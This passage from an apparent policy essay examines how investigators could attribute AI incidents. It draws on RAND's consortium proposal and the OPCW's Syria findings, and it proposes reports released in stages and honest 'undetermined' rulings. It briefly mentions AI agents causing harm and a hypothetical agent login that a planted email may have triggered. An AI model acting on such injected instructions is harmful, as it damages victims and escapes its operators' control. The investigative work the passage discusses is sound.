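In a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments. It would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. Victims would ask it to investigate and give it access to their networks. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would do the technical work, and the other members would look for errors in it. The accused could respond before publication. The consortium would then publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any minority opinion, and leave punishment to others.

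The proposal has sensible rules but would work less well for AI incidents than for ordinary hacks. It relies on the victim's computers for much of the evidence. The consortium would have no subpoena power, so it would need agreements like METR's to see a developer's records, and those agreements might let the company redact material. Many of the consortium's experts would also come from the industry under investigation.

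Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether the consortium could work without states. Rid and Buchanan think that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases need government intelligence, and they want the consortium to say so when they arise. Their approach seems right for a criminal running an open-weight model, whom private researchers can often trace. For a laboratory in an uncooperative state, the consortium would probably have to say in most cases that it needed government intelligence.

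A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had blamed Syria's government for several chemical attacks, but Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019.

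Syria refused to cooperate with the team, which had to rely on witnesses, satellite images, weapon fragments and laboratory results. Because Syria had declared its chemical stockpile in 2013, chemists knew the impurities in its ingredients for sarin, a nerve agent, and could look for them in samples from an attack. A developer's fingerprints, deposited abroad before an incident, could provide a similar comparison if the developer's government later refused access.

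In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. Syria and Russia rejected the finding and argued that the OPCW had no authority to assign blame. The members nevertheless suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15. In January 2023 the team also blamed the air force for the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people. A year later it blamed the Islamic State group for a 2015 attack, and that finding made it harder to accuse the team of serving Syria's enemies. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW in.

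The rejection didn't stop most members from acting on the finding, although losing voting rights is a mild penalty for using nerve agents. The OPCW handled an internal dispute less well. Two former inspectors disagreed with an earlier OPCW report on Douma, leaked documents revealed the dispute, and Russia used them to attack the whole inquiry. If the OPCW had published the dissent with a reply, as RAND proposes for its consortium, the leak would have had much less effect.

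Davis and colleagues cite two other findings that gained wide acceptance despite denials: that North Korea sank the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, and that a missile from Russian units brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. Several countries took part in each investigation and published technical evidence. But the UN Security Council condemned the attack on the Cheonan without saying who was responsible.

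No treaty on AI incidents exists, so an equivalent of the OPCW's team would take years to create. A national body could start sooner by inviting investigators from the countries of the developer, the operator and the victim, roughly as air accident inquiries do. The investigators would get access under the home country's law, and the foreign members could vouch for how the team had used it.

### Staff, speed and political control

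Any new investigative body may struggle to find independent staff, because few people can read thousands of agent transcripts or test a model's weights, and many of them work for the developers or depend on them for access. A standing roster of researchers from universities, security companies and public institutes would help. These researchers would get security clearance in advance, disclose their contracts and stay out of cases involving recent clients.

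A roster would need to be large, though. Ten cases a year, each needing eight people for six weeks, would take 480 person-weeks. If each expert could spare four weeks a year, the roster would need 120 experts, plus more to cover conflicts of interest. Eleven permanent investigators working 44 weeks a year could do the same amount of work. The body should therefore pay well enough to hire a permanent core, and use the roster for rare skills and emergencies. It would probably still have too few people in its first years, so it should take fewer cases then.

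Delay is harder to fix. The report on the Douma attack came out nearly five years later, but a government may have to decide within days whether to shut down a model or accuse another country. Rid and Buchanan treat time as one of the main limits on the quality of attribution, and note that political events can move faster than an investigation.

But these decisions don't all require the same information. To contain an agent, officials need to know which system is running and where, and they can find out later why it acted. Under the incident regime Ortega proposes, an agency could coordinate emergency containment before it investigates causes. To retaliate against a country, a government needs good evidence that someone there gave the order.

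The investigators could therefore report in stages:

| Stage | What the report covers | What readers can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Within three days | Confirmed harm, technical indicators, and which evidence companies must preserve | Containing the agent and warning others |
| Within a month | The likely model and operator, with a grade for each | Suspending a model, replacing credentials |
| Within a year | Instructions, motive and, where possible, training | Penalties, new rules, diplomatic action |

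People often keep believing an early report after later findings correct it. OpenAI's first explanation of the July agents' motive was incomplete, and many people will have read only that one. Each report should therefore begin with what has changed since the last one. Publication can also alert the culprits. When the security company Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Before the first report appears, investigators should make sure that cloud hosts and victims have saved their records.

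A politician could also close the investigating body or steer it. Closure has a precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was dissolved in the middle of an investigation. Steering would be harder to notice. An appointee could decline awkward cases, delay a report until after an election, or soften a grade from "very likely" to "likely".

Fixed terms, a separate budget and legal deadlines for publication would make interference more visible. RAND also suggests letting a minority of members open a case, as four of the nine justices can at the US Supreme Court, so that a chair with a loyal majority couldn't ignore an incident. These measures wouldn't stop a government willing to break the rules or cut off funding.

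Foreign members offer better protection, as long as they have the right to publish independently. If the US government closed an inquiry, investigators from Britain or Japan could still release what they had seen. American security officials would object to foreigners handling frontier weights, but foreign members could do most of the checking without them, using fingerprints, match scores and selected transcripts. No member state should have a veto, because governments may bargain over the wording.

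### When the answer is "undetermined"

Investigators in other fields regularly say that they don't know. Doctors completing American death certificates can record that they could not determine whether a death was an accident, suicide or homicide. The NTSB often reports that an engine lost power for reasons it could not determine. In 2020 the OPCW's fact-finding mission said it could not establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in two alleged attacks in Syria, including one that the Syrian government had blamed on rebels.

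An AI report should apply the word to individual questions, not to the whole incident. A report on the courier's portal might say the following.

| Question | Finding | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What software logged in? | Almost certainly an AI agent (high confidence) | None that matters |
| Which model ran it? | Likely a particular open-weight model (low confidence) | The operator's inference log |
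| Who launched it? | Very likely the furniture shop (moderate confidence) | Payment records for one rented server |
| Did a planted email cause the login? | Undetermined | The shop deleted that week's email |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Undetermined | The shop had retrained the model and kept no records |

Every entry should also list the explanations that investigators considered and the evidence against each, so that readers can judge for themselves how a new fact affects them. If a backup of the deleted email turned up a year later, for example, they would know which finding to reopen.

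When a report can't determine the cause, it should also explain why. "Undetermined because the shop deleted the email after our preservation order" means something different from "undetermined because the complete record fits two explanations". If the report didn't distinguish them, a developer could escape an embarrassing finding by losing its logs. The missing records still wouldn't prove that the developer was guilty of the original act. People can easily read the same gap in opposite ways, as the SilkAir 185 investigators did when they disagreed over a silent recorder. The report should name whoever lost or withheld the evidence and leave the penalty to a court.

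A body that always named a culprit would eventually lose the public's trust. Suppose it investigates 100 incidents and has enough evidence to identify who was responsible in 80. If it guesses between two suspects in the other 20 and gets half right, it will have made ten false accusations. A leak or a seized server will expose some of these over time. Readers can't tell which findings were guesses, so they have to doubt all 100, and anyone the body accuses can point to its known mistakes. If it had called the 20 cases undetermined, readers could still trust the other 80 findings.

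An investigator who doesn't want to offend a large company or a powerful country might also answer "undetermined" even when the evidence supports a finding. Outside experts should be able to review a sample of cases ruled undetermined, in confidence and with the full evidence, and publish how often they would have reached a finding.
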